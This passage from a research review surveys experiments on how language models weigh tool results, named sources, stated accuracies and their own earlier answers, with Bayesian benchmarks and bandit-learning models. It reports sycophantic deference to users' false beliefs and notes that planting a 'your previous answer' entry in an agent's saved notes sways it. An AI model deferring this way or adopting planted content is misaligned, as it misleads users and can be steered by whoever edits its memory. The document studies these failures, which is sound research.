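These models seem less trusting in their reasoning than in their answers. Their internal activations also differed after true and false results, and in three models a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from activations recorded after the first code result. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with false results generally made the models adopt the tool's results less often, but a strong push also reduced accuracy when the tool was right.

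Yang and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Telling six models to compare tool results with what they already knew cut adoption of false search answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with genuine results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results through further tool use cut adoption to 70.0% without lowering accuracy. With the code executor, the same instruction cut adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%. Verification might work better in practice. The experiment altered later search results in the same way and changed the output of each rerun program by the same factor, so an agent that checked a result by using the same tool again could easily find the same error.

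Reliability labels had little effect on how often models adopted false search answers. Models adopted 70.3% of those labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical scores of 0.10 and 0.95, the rates differed by only 2.2 percentage points. Whether the label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X also made little difference. Without any label, models adopted 75.4%, about the same as with "High". This comparison isn't exact, because only the labelled runs told models to consider the labels, but it suggests that models treat an ordinary search result as highly reliable by default.

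Further training did not help much either. The most consistent method trained models to prefer responses that resisted the false result. It lowered adoption of that result in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 percentage points.

Having a search tool can also make a model more confident in wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, to state its confidence in each answer. They compared its confidence on questions that it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 0.859 without search, 0.911 when a prompt told it to search, and 0.967 after training to use search. On a set of competition maths problems, using code lowered its average confidence from 0.968 without a tool to 0.904 with prompting and 0.879 after training.

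Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Running code gives a definite result, while search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer. Their scores measure belief in an answer, not trust in a tool, and come from one small model. In later experiments, the researchers rewarded models for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, which reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%.

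### Trust in names and roles

Search results usually include the name of a publisher or shop, and a model may have seen that name thousands of times in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether such names affect what models select. They attached different publishers' names to two news stories with the same content and asked the models which story had higher journalistic standards. The 12 models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the publishers similarly.

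Some of these preferences are sensible. When recommending readings, models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics and 19% on computer vision. Others make less sense. Models often judged a news source's prestige differently when given its age in years than when given the year it was founded, although both convey the same fact.

Khan and colleagues also gave models real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Swapping the source names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources.

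In live searches, a source's name can matter more to an agent than the quality of what the source offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched for products, hotels and research papers. They first worked out which websites each agent preferred when two results met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs where one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent tended to avoid, the typical agent selected the worse result 68% of the time. When the better result came from the preferred site instead, it selected the worse one 2% of the time.

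The worse result might have had advantages that the list of requirements missed. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the source names and kept the titles and content the same. Every model selected a result more often when it carried a preferred source's name in all three kinds of search, by up to 65 percentage points for products.

They also showed that training can create such a preference by training three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the trained models chose it 70% to 75% of the time even if both products were equally good. When it had the better product in only 20% of the examples, they chose it 24% to 29% of the time. Prior trust can therefore reflect a track record learned in training. Using it to break a tie is reasonable, but the live searches suggest that it can also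 override evidence about the item.

Models can strongly prefer some sources over others without the preferred ones being more reliable. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (July 2026) used the *Learn2Discern* benchmark to test 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They asked each model for numerical facts, told it that a particular news website had given a different figure, and asked again. The 132 websites varied in popularity and in reliability, measured by a combination of several news-site ratings.

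Across nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model revised its answer was almost unrelated to the website's reliability (a correlation of about 0.03) or popularity (0.07). When two websites made equally inaccurate claims about the same question, models revised their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

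Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each website before revising their answers, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the site's reliability score. The revisions then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the actual score. The models had some information about which sites were reliable but used it imperfectly, even just after writing it down.

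Khan's and Song's experiments found strong preferences where *Learn2Discern* found almost none, but the tasks were different. Khan's and Song's models chose between competing items with names attached, while those in *Learn2Discern* revised a number after seeing a single website's claim. Yang's source labels also made little difference when all the results supported the same false answer. A website's name may matter more when a model chooses between sources than when it decides how far to believe one.

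Describing a source's role can have a large effect even when there is only one source. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with an answer attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The supplied answer was right half the time, whichever group it was attributed to. On reading-comprehension questions, models gave the same wrong answer as nine experts 36.5% of the time, and the same wrong answer as nine other models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

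In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested seldom changed their answers, but when the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the expert's answer. When the person was a friend, most changes were towards the other language model's answer.

Some models follow experts far more readily than crowds. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on multiple-choice questions in five languages. It measured how often a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer after reading that someone else had chosen that answer. Overall, models switched 41.1% of the time when the wrong answer came from "a subject expert" and 12.5% when it came from "most people who saw this question". Claude switched 37.0% of the time for the expert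 and 1.3% for another AI assistant.

Trusting experts more is sensible, but models can also respond to superficial signs of credibility. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding impossible statistics to a source's claim increased its influence nearly as much as adding valid ones. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting information from invented sources of different types. Simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse a model's preference between the sources.

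Recent models give hearsay less weight. Jhang asked 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, how likely a statement about a scene was, then added one relevant sentence and asked again. In 13 of the 15, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when the added sentence began with "Someone said that" than when it was presented as something the model had learned.

### Telling a model how reliable a source is

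If the prompt states how often a source is right, Bayes' rule determines exactly how far the model's answer should move. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, which for a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, 88% about 2, and 12% about −2.

In log-odds, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting probability. Evidence that adds 1 unit raises 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98%. Log-odds therefore help with the ceiling problem, although a researcher needs many repeated answers to tell 98% from 99%.

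Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, a paper from October 2026, applied this to questions with four options. The prompt described a predictor that was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and then named the option it had picked. If that option is correct, the chance that the predictor would name it is *r*. If a different option is correct, the chance is (1 − *r*) / 3. Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes:

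shift = log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

At 25% accuracy the predictor is no better than chance, so the shift is zero. Below that, the model should become less likely to choose the option the predictor names. Guo and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each, sampling about 200 answers per question for each stated accuracy.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen's average shift | Gemma's average shift |
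|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Both models moved towards the named option even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. When a predictor that is right 5% of the time names an option that a model would otherwise choose half the time, the model's chance of choosing it should fall to 14%. A shift as large as Qwen's average would raise it to 93%.

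These shifts combine trust in the source with a general tendency to favour whatever option the prompt mentions. This tendency appears even when the source deserves no trust. Hints from "my dog" produced average shifts of at least 2, and hints from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still produced an average of about 0.44. In some of their reasoning, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction.

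A better measure of trust is how much the shift changes with the stated accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, the shift should increase by 5.89 as the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%. Qwen's shift increased by 1.46, about a quarter as much, and Gemma's by 0.40. The models could use negative information, since they could move away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer, but they didn't treat a very low stated accuracy that way.

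Larger models vary in how they respond to stated accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra, whose audit appeared in September 2026, also described the source of the wrong answer as being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. These are the rates at which models switched to it after first choosing the right answer:

| Model | 20% label | 50% label | 90% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
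| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the label, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen largely ignored it. How often they should have switched depends on how sure they were of their own answers, which Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure. The benchmark's English questions have up to ten options. With ten options and random errors, a suggestion from a source that is right 20% of the time makes the suggested answer 2.25 times as likely relative to each alternative. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 81. A Bayesian should therefore often switch for the 90% source, but should switch for the 20% source only if it already found the suggested answer nearly half as likely as its own. Qwen's response barely changed with the label, which doesn't fit this pattern.

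The audit didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after reading an irrelevant sentence, so the lowest rates may partly reflect ordinary changes of answer. It also tested models without extended reasoning. Even so, all four models switched more often for an unspecified "subject expert" than for a source described as 90% accurate. Claude switched 37.0% of the time for the expert and 20.3% of the time for the other source.

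### Why a single exposure can't measure updating

Apart from Song's training experiment, these studies don't tell the model whether the source was right after it answers, so it can't learn from the source's successes and failures. The results therefore measure prior trust, not learning rates. They also don't show how much evidence it would take to change that trust, so two models with the same adoption rate could react very differently to a source's next failure.

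A model's response to a stated accuracy also can't show how it would respond to a track record. It might ignore a "90%" label but respond to a record of nine correct answers in ten, or do the opposite. Similarly, a single false result can't show what happens when a tool keeps failing. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading tool feedback can leave agents worse off than no feedback.

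Even repeated measurements of adoption could mislead, because equal changes in trust can change the adoption rate by different amounts. For example, a model might use a search result whenever its trust in the tool is higher than its confidence in its own answer. If its trust is 0.94 and its confidence is higher than that on 32% of questions, its adoption rate is 68%. If its confidence is between 0.91 and 0.94 on many of the other questions, and never between 0.94 and 0.97, lowering trust to 0.91 would sharply reduce the adoption rate, while raising it to 0.97 would have no effect. The model would appear to learn only from failures, even though its trust changed by the same amount in both directions.

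If researchers ask questions the model can't answer, its confidence in its own answers no longer affects whether it accepts the tool's. But it may then accept nearly everything the tool returns, which leaves little room to measure an increase in trust. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering a second tool and adjusting the two tools' stated records until the model chooses each about half the time. Its choices can then shift in either direction after the next success or failure.

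## How models treat information that agrees or clashes with their own answer

A model often has its own answer before it sees a source's, and it may more readily accept information that agrees with it. Researchers first studied this in retrieval, where software finds documents and adds them to the model's context. A retrieval conflict occurs when one of these documents contradicts what the model learned in training.

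Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted their stored knowledge. But when the context also contained a document that matched that knowledge, the models favoured the matching one. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models adopted a retrieved claim more often when they were less confident in their own answer.

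Neither pattern is necessarily a bias. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and reads two equally reliable documents, one for it and one against. The documents cancel out, so the model should still be 80% sure. If it always gives the answer it rates most likely, its answer will agree with the supporting document every time. To detect a bias, researchers need to know how confident the model was beforehand, how reliable the source is supposed to be, and how much the model's confidence then changes. Later experiments began to measure or control these factors. They also separated the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of seeing its own earlier answers.

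### Showing a model its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They set the wrong option far enough from the right one that the model answered correctly about three quarters of the time. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options instead of asking it for a number. This avoids a problem Kumaran (2026) describes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, that the confidence a model reports reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

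In a second turn, the model saw the question again with advice attributed to another language model. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The model faced every question in all 36 combinations. Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, because people remember their answers.

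Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. After opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the first answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed its answer.

The Bayesian benchmark follows from the stated accuracy. If the model's confidence in its first answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *r* disagrees, that confidence should become

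*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If the adviser agrees, *r* and 1 − *r* swap places. A model that is 75% confident in its answer should therefore lower its confidence to 56% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, and raise it to 88% when the adviser agrees.

When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the benchmark after opposing advice and 1.095 times as far after agreeing advice. In the example, these averages would lower the model's confidence to 27% instead of 56% after opposing advice, and raise it to 89% instead of 88% after agreeing advice.

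Gemma also overreacted by switching answers too readily. On a two-option question, a Bayesian switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its advice should change nothing. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its own confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to about 92% and 96%.

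The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian level, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The model was almost perfectly calibrated when it saw neither advice nor its own answer. Seeing its own answer made it 21 points overconfident, although this gave it no new information. Opposing advice alone made it 30 points underconfident. These errors largely offset each other when both were present, so testing only that combination might suggest that the model updates nearly as it should.

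The two effects can coexist because they come from different parts of the context. Seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence in that answer, whatever the adviser says. Opposing advice lowers that confidence too far, even when the answer is hidden. After subtracting the boost that came from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues still found that opposing advice moved confidence twice as far as it should.

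Only the boost in confidence that the model gets from its own first answer resembles confirmation bias. That answer came from the model's own knowledge, which already determines its confidence, so treating the answer as further support counts the same knowledge twice. Overreacting to opposing advice is the opposite of confirmation bias, which would lead the model to give that advice too little weight.

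Kumaran and colleagues call the boost a choice-supportive bias and conclude that the models did not show confirmation bias under these conditions, because agreeing advice got roughly the right weight. That conclusion is better supported for hidden answers, because when the answer was visible, confidence was mostly above 90% and agreeing advice had little room to raise it. The benchmark may also give agreement too much weight. The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, and two such models are likely to share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A response of 1.095 times the benchmark could therefore be a larger overreaction than it looks.

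### Why the model sticks to its answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for why a model tends to keep an answer it can see. One was that the model simply copies the answer. To check this, they gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question, not simply copying.

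Text in the context might also influence a model more than knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers put the latitudes of 400 invented cities in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the third test, the prompt said that the first answer came from a different language model, and seeing that answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect depended on the answer appearing to be the model's own.

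An agent can usually see its own earlier answers, so the visible condition is the more realistic one. If the agent has already written down a founding date and a search tool returns a different one, it may treat its own note as a second source supporting the first date.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also stuck to their own answers more when those answers were visible to them than when they were hidden. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but o1-preview could not be checked for this because its developer did not give access to the necessary probabilities. In a version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues keep both findings and report that they hold for reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions.

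Newer models seem to favour answers attributed to them less strongly than older models do. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model an answer it had not preferred, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour this answer over its original one in 91% of cases when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. The gap between the "own" and "another AI" rates was 31 to 74 percentage points in the three models Wang and Koch class as older, and 5 to 27 in the five newer ones. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap.

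The effect depended mainly on the word "your". Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted answer 35.8% of the time when the prompt called it "your" previous answer and 10.0% when the wording was neutral. Anyone who can write to an agent's saved notes could exploit this by inserting an opinion the agent never gave. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted answers they had adopted, even after being given arguments for their original answers, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%.

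### Claims that are far from the model's view

Models may also shift proportionally less toward a claim when it is further from their own answer. Wang and Koch gave each model arguments for positions one to six points away from its own on the moral scale. The model's average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward positions up to two points away, and 7% to 24% of the way toward positions at least four points away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models.

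Positions further from a model's own answer might come with weaker arguments, so Wang and Koch had another model rate how persuasive and clear the arguments were. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%.

This resistance favours existing views, but it is hard to call a bias, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers and so no Bayesian benchmark. The resistance also may not extend to factual questions. On 17 such questions, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move towards the false answer at all.

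The clearest sign that models resist contradiction comes from tests of reasoning with exceptions. If a model is told that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird, it should conclude that Tweety probably flies, then withdraw that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) compared how well models handled new information that fitted their conclusion and information that undermined it. The models did significantly worse with undermining information in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The gap was 8.2 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B and 93.5 for GPT-5.1, which correctly changed a "yes" to a "no" only 3.5% of the time.

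GPT-5.1 is a capable model, so its failure rate of over 96% may reflect a consistent but different idea of what still follows after an exception, rather than simple stubbornness. Still, models generally underreacted, the opposite of what happened in Kumaran's experiment, possibly in part because the new information took a different form. Kumaran's adviser named the other option, and Guo and colleagues found that models drift towards any option the prompt names. A fact about penguins doesn't name an answer, so the model has to work out for itself that its conclusion no longer holds.

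These experiments all measure belief in a claim or preference for a moral position, not trust. A model that rejects a claim may distrust the source, be too confident in its own answer, or rarely change any of its answers.

### Deference and warranted correction

The last possibility matters for sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings taught models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophantic models are mostly giving one kind of source too much weight.

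In October 2026, researchers reported tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, choosing the one another model found most plausible, and varied who made the claim. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from a credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The user had more influence than an unspecified third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. They also followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for it.

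In some runs, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would read their answers. The user's false belief had about the same effect as in the other runs, though models seeking the user's approval should have deferred less when the user couldn't see the answer.

They then added questions that the models had answered incorrectly, with the user or source supporting the correct answer. These made up half of the questions, so refusing to change an answer was as likely to be wrong as right.

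| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Resisting false claims and telling good sources from bad ones are different skills. Opus 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 (first column), but it also rejects most corrections from credible sources (second column). Sonnet 5 defers to almost everyone, but its answers depend more on who is speaking, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the user and the source, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

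Opus 5 may be more confident in its own answers, which would make any source less likely to change them. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself. They added prompts that warned the model against agreeing with users, and in two small open-weight models they also altered the internal activations. These measures reduced deference to both users and credible sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

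The researchers tested whether the two behaviours share a mechanism by setting individual weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic responses from each model and estimated how much less likely zeroing each weight would make those responses. For a small change, the estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where *w* is the weight and ℓ is the loss, which rises as the response becomes less likely. They left weights that mattered for ordinary answers unchanged and zeroed the 1,000 others with the highest estimates, about one weight in ten million.

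The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. They also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although no such examples were used to choose the weights. Their general abilities hardly changed, and they could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not explain the result.

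Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only responses to reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. By comparison, two selections based on different samples of sycophantic responses shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the weights involved in the two kinds of response overlap but aren't identical.

A model may therefore have a low adoption rate because it rarely revises its answers, whatever the source, so measuring trust requires comparing sources within the same model. The overlap also suggests that training a model to resist bad tools could make it resist good ones too.

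### When a source is worth consulting

How reliable a source has to be depends on how good the model is without it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the minimum from three accuracies. *G* is how often the model is right alone, *P*₊ how often it is right after the source supplies a correct answer, and *P*₋ how often it is right after the source supplies a wrong one. If the source is right with probability *r*, the model's accuracy with the source is *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. Setting this equal to *G* gives the break-even reliability:

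*r* = (*G* − *P*₋) / (*P*₊ − *P*₋)

Suppose a weak model is right 50% of the time alone, 95% after a correct answer from the source and 10% after a wrong one. It benefits from any source that is right more than 47% of the time. A stronger model might be right 90% of the time alone, 98% after a correct answer and 40% after a wrong one, so it would benefit only from a source that is right more than 86% of the time. A source that is right 75% of the time would raise the weak model's accuracy from 50% to 74% and lower the strong model's from 90% to about 84%.

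The experiments by Yang and colleagues on false tool results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool must be for real agents to benefit from it. Their agents answered 54.7% of factual questions correctly without search. Assuming that agents kept their correct answers whenever they did not adopt the false one, they would still have answered about 24% of the questions correctly when given false results. With genuine results, six of the models were right 94.2% of the time. On these figures, a search tool has to be right only about 44% of the time to be worth using. On the arithmetic tasks, agents were right 85.3% of the time without the code executor, and the same calculation shows that it would have to be right at least 66% of the time. It can therefore be sensible to rely heavily on a mediocre search tool, even when relying as heavily on an equally accurate code executor would do harm.

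A single trust score can't capture the case where a source is good enough for hard questions but not for easy ones. In that case, consulting the source only when the model is likely to be wrong works better than always or never consulting it. The formula also holds the model's response to the source constant, however reliable the source turns out to be. A model that learned from the source's failures would change *P*₊ and *P*₋ over time, and could lower its break-even point by ignoring more of the source's wrong answers.

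Kawada and Kellis tested their theory on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, in more than ten million trials. As predicted, the same evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. They measured how probable the model found each possible answer before it saw any advice, then showed it one of those answers as a tool result or a user's remark. Their model of what happens next compares the answer shown with an alternative:

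log final odds = *w* × log initial odds + push from the evidence

Here *w* is the weight a model gives to its own initial view. For a Bayesian, it is 1. In arithmetic, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. Suppose a model initially assigns the correct answer to a sum, 127, nine times the probability of 137. If *w* is 0.5, the lower weight on that initial view reduces the odds to three to one when a calculator returns 137, before the result is counted as evidence.

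Models were easier to persuade of answers they already found plausible, including their own typical mistakes. A Bayesian would show the same pattern more strongly, because it puts more weight (*w*) on its own view, so the pattern alone isn't evidence of confirmation bias. By this measure, the models give their own view too little weight. Sources that make the same mistakes as the model do more damage than sources that make random errors at the same rate.

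A low *w* may also explain the lopsided updating that Kumaran and colleagues found when the first answer was hidden. If advice makes a model give less weight to its own view, its confidence falls somewhat whatever the advice is, which enlarges the drop after opposing advice and reduces the rise after agreeing advice. In the earlier example, where the model is 75% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, a *w* of 0.48 plus a moderate pull towards any option named in the prompt gives confidence of 27% after opposing advice and 89% after agreeing advice. The pull alone doesn't fit both figures, because a pull strong enough to produce the 27% would also raise confidence after agreeing advice to 96%. On this explanation, the model has no special sensitivity to contradiction. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments used different models and tasks, and the example applies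 average ratios to a single case.

Discounting also compounds over longer exchanges. If each new message halves the weight of everything before it, the model's initial view keeps an eighth of its original weight after three messages, and the latest message counts most. Kawada and Kellis observed order effects of the kind their formula predicts. An agent that consults several tools could therefore believe whichever one it called last.

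Models sometimes adopt answers they can recognize as wrong. In logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when a source supplied it during the task. Yang and colleagues saw similar behavior in agents that mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but didn't account for it in their answers. Kawada and Kellis therefore argue that a model's use of evidence depends on the model's own properties, not just on how much it trusts the source.

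### Whether agreement builds trust

An agreement asymmetry shows confirmation bias in trust updating only if the model also changes its view of a source after the source agrees or disagrees with it, and then relies on that source more or less the next time. None of the experiments above measures this, because they test each question separately.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna for its opinion on twenty mild matters, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They then told the model that it held that opinion either firmly or tentatively, and showed it up to five earlier statements by another agent, some agreeing with the model and some not. Without being told who was right, the model rated the chance that the agent's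 judgement on the theme was sound, from 0 to 100, and rated it again after the agent made a new statement.

Caticha and colleagues compared the changes with a rule derived from Bayesian learning, in which the receiver is unsure about both the issue and the speaker. Under this rule, agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it. When a trusted speaker disagrees, the receiver's less certain belief changes more, so a receiver with a firm opinion on the issue and a vague impression of the speaker will mostly revise the impression. Luna's rating moved in the direction the rule predicts in 86.0% of 712 cases, and the sizes of the changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the predicted sizes.

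At least one recent model, Luna, rates a source as sounder for agreeing with it. This may be reasonable, since agreement can be fair evidence of competence, as it was for Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers. The comparison can't show whether Luna overreacts, because the researchers fitted the overall size of the updates to the data. The ratings also record what Luna said about the agent's judgement, rather than how much Luna relied on it. Luna rated that judgement on the same theme the two had just discussed, so calling it sound may be little more than a way of repeating its own opinion.

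No published experiment seems to have tested whether past agreement, without feedback, changes how much a language model later relies on a source. A researcher could adapt Pescetelli and Yeung's design by finding questions that a model reliably gets right and others it reliably gets wrong, then building two equally accurate sources, one of which shares the model's mistakes. After a series of questions without feedback, the two sources would give conflicting answers about an invented company, about which the model has no prior information. If the model chose the answer from the source that shared its mistakes, agreement would have increased its trust in that source even though the other was just as accurate.

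## What models learn from good and bad outcomes of their own choices

Agents sometimes find out whether a choice worked, and can then learn from the outcome instead of from agreement. The best-known test of whether language models learn equally from good and bad outcomes uses slot machines, so it measures choices between options rather than trust in sources. But a payout resembles a correct answer from a tool, and the test can show whether a model learns more from outcomes that show its own choices were good.

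### Two slot machines and two learning rates

In this task, a player chooses between two slot machines many times. Each machine pays out with a fixed probability, which the player can discover only by playing. Psychologists usually analyse the choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model, which applies the learning rule described earlier for trust to the value a player puts on each machine. To check for uneven learning, they give the rule two learning rates, α₊ and α₋:

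after a better-than-expected outcome: new value = old value + α₊ × (outcome − old value)

after a worse-than-expected outcome: new value = old value + α₋ × (outcome − old value)

Researchers see only the choices, so they also need a rule that connects values to choices:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (value of A − value of B)

A player with a high β nearly always picks the machine it values more, and a player with a β of zero picks at random. Researchers look for the values of α₊, α₋ and β that best fit the player's choices.

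Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested this with Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They told the model that it would visit four casinos 24 times each and should win as much money as possible. Each casino had two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. In two casinos, one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In another casino, both machines paid out 75% of the time, and in the last, both paid out 25% of the time. Before each of the 96 choices, the prompt listed the machines already played and what they had paid.

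As Claude played, the average amount it missed out on by not choosing the better machine fell from 9 to 5 cents per choice. Over 50 simulated runs, its average learning rate was 0.87 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 after worse-than-expected ones.

In this example, a machine starts at a value of 0.5, a payout counts as 1, and no payout counts as 0. At these rates, a payout raises the machine's value to 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.935. A loss then lowers it to 0.935 − 0.10 × 0.935 = 0.84. The value would drop back below 0.5 only after six losses in a row following the payout. A player with a rate of 0.485 for both outcomes, the average of Claude's two rates, would value the machine at 0.38 after the same win and loss.

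A player with Claude's rates ends up overrating both good and bad machines. If it keeps playing a machine that pays out with probability *p*, its estimate settles around the point where the rises and falls balance:

average estimate = *p*α₊ / (*p*α₊ + (1 − *p*)α₋)

The player estimates a payout rate of 74% for a machine that pays out 25% of the time and 96% for one that pays out 75%. The player still ranks the machines correctly, but the estimated gap between them is 22 percentage points instead of 50.

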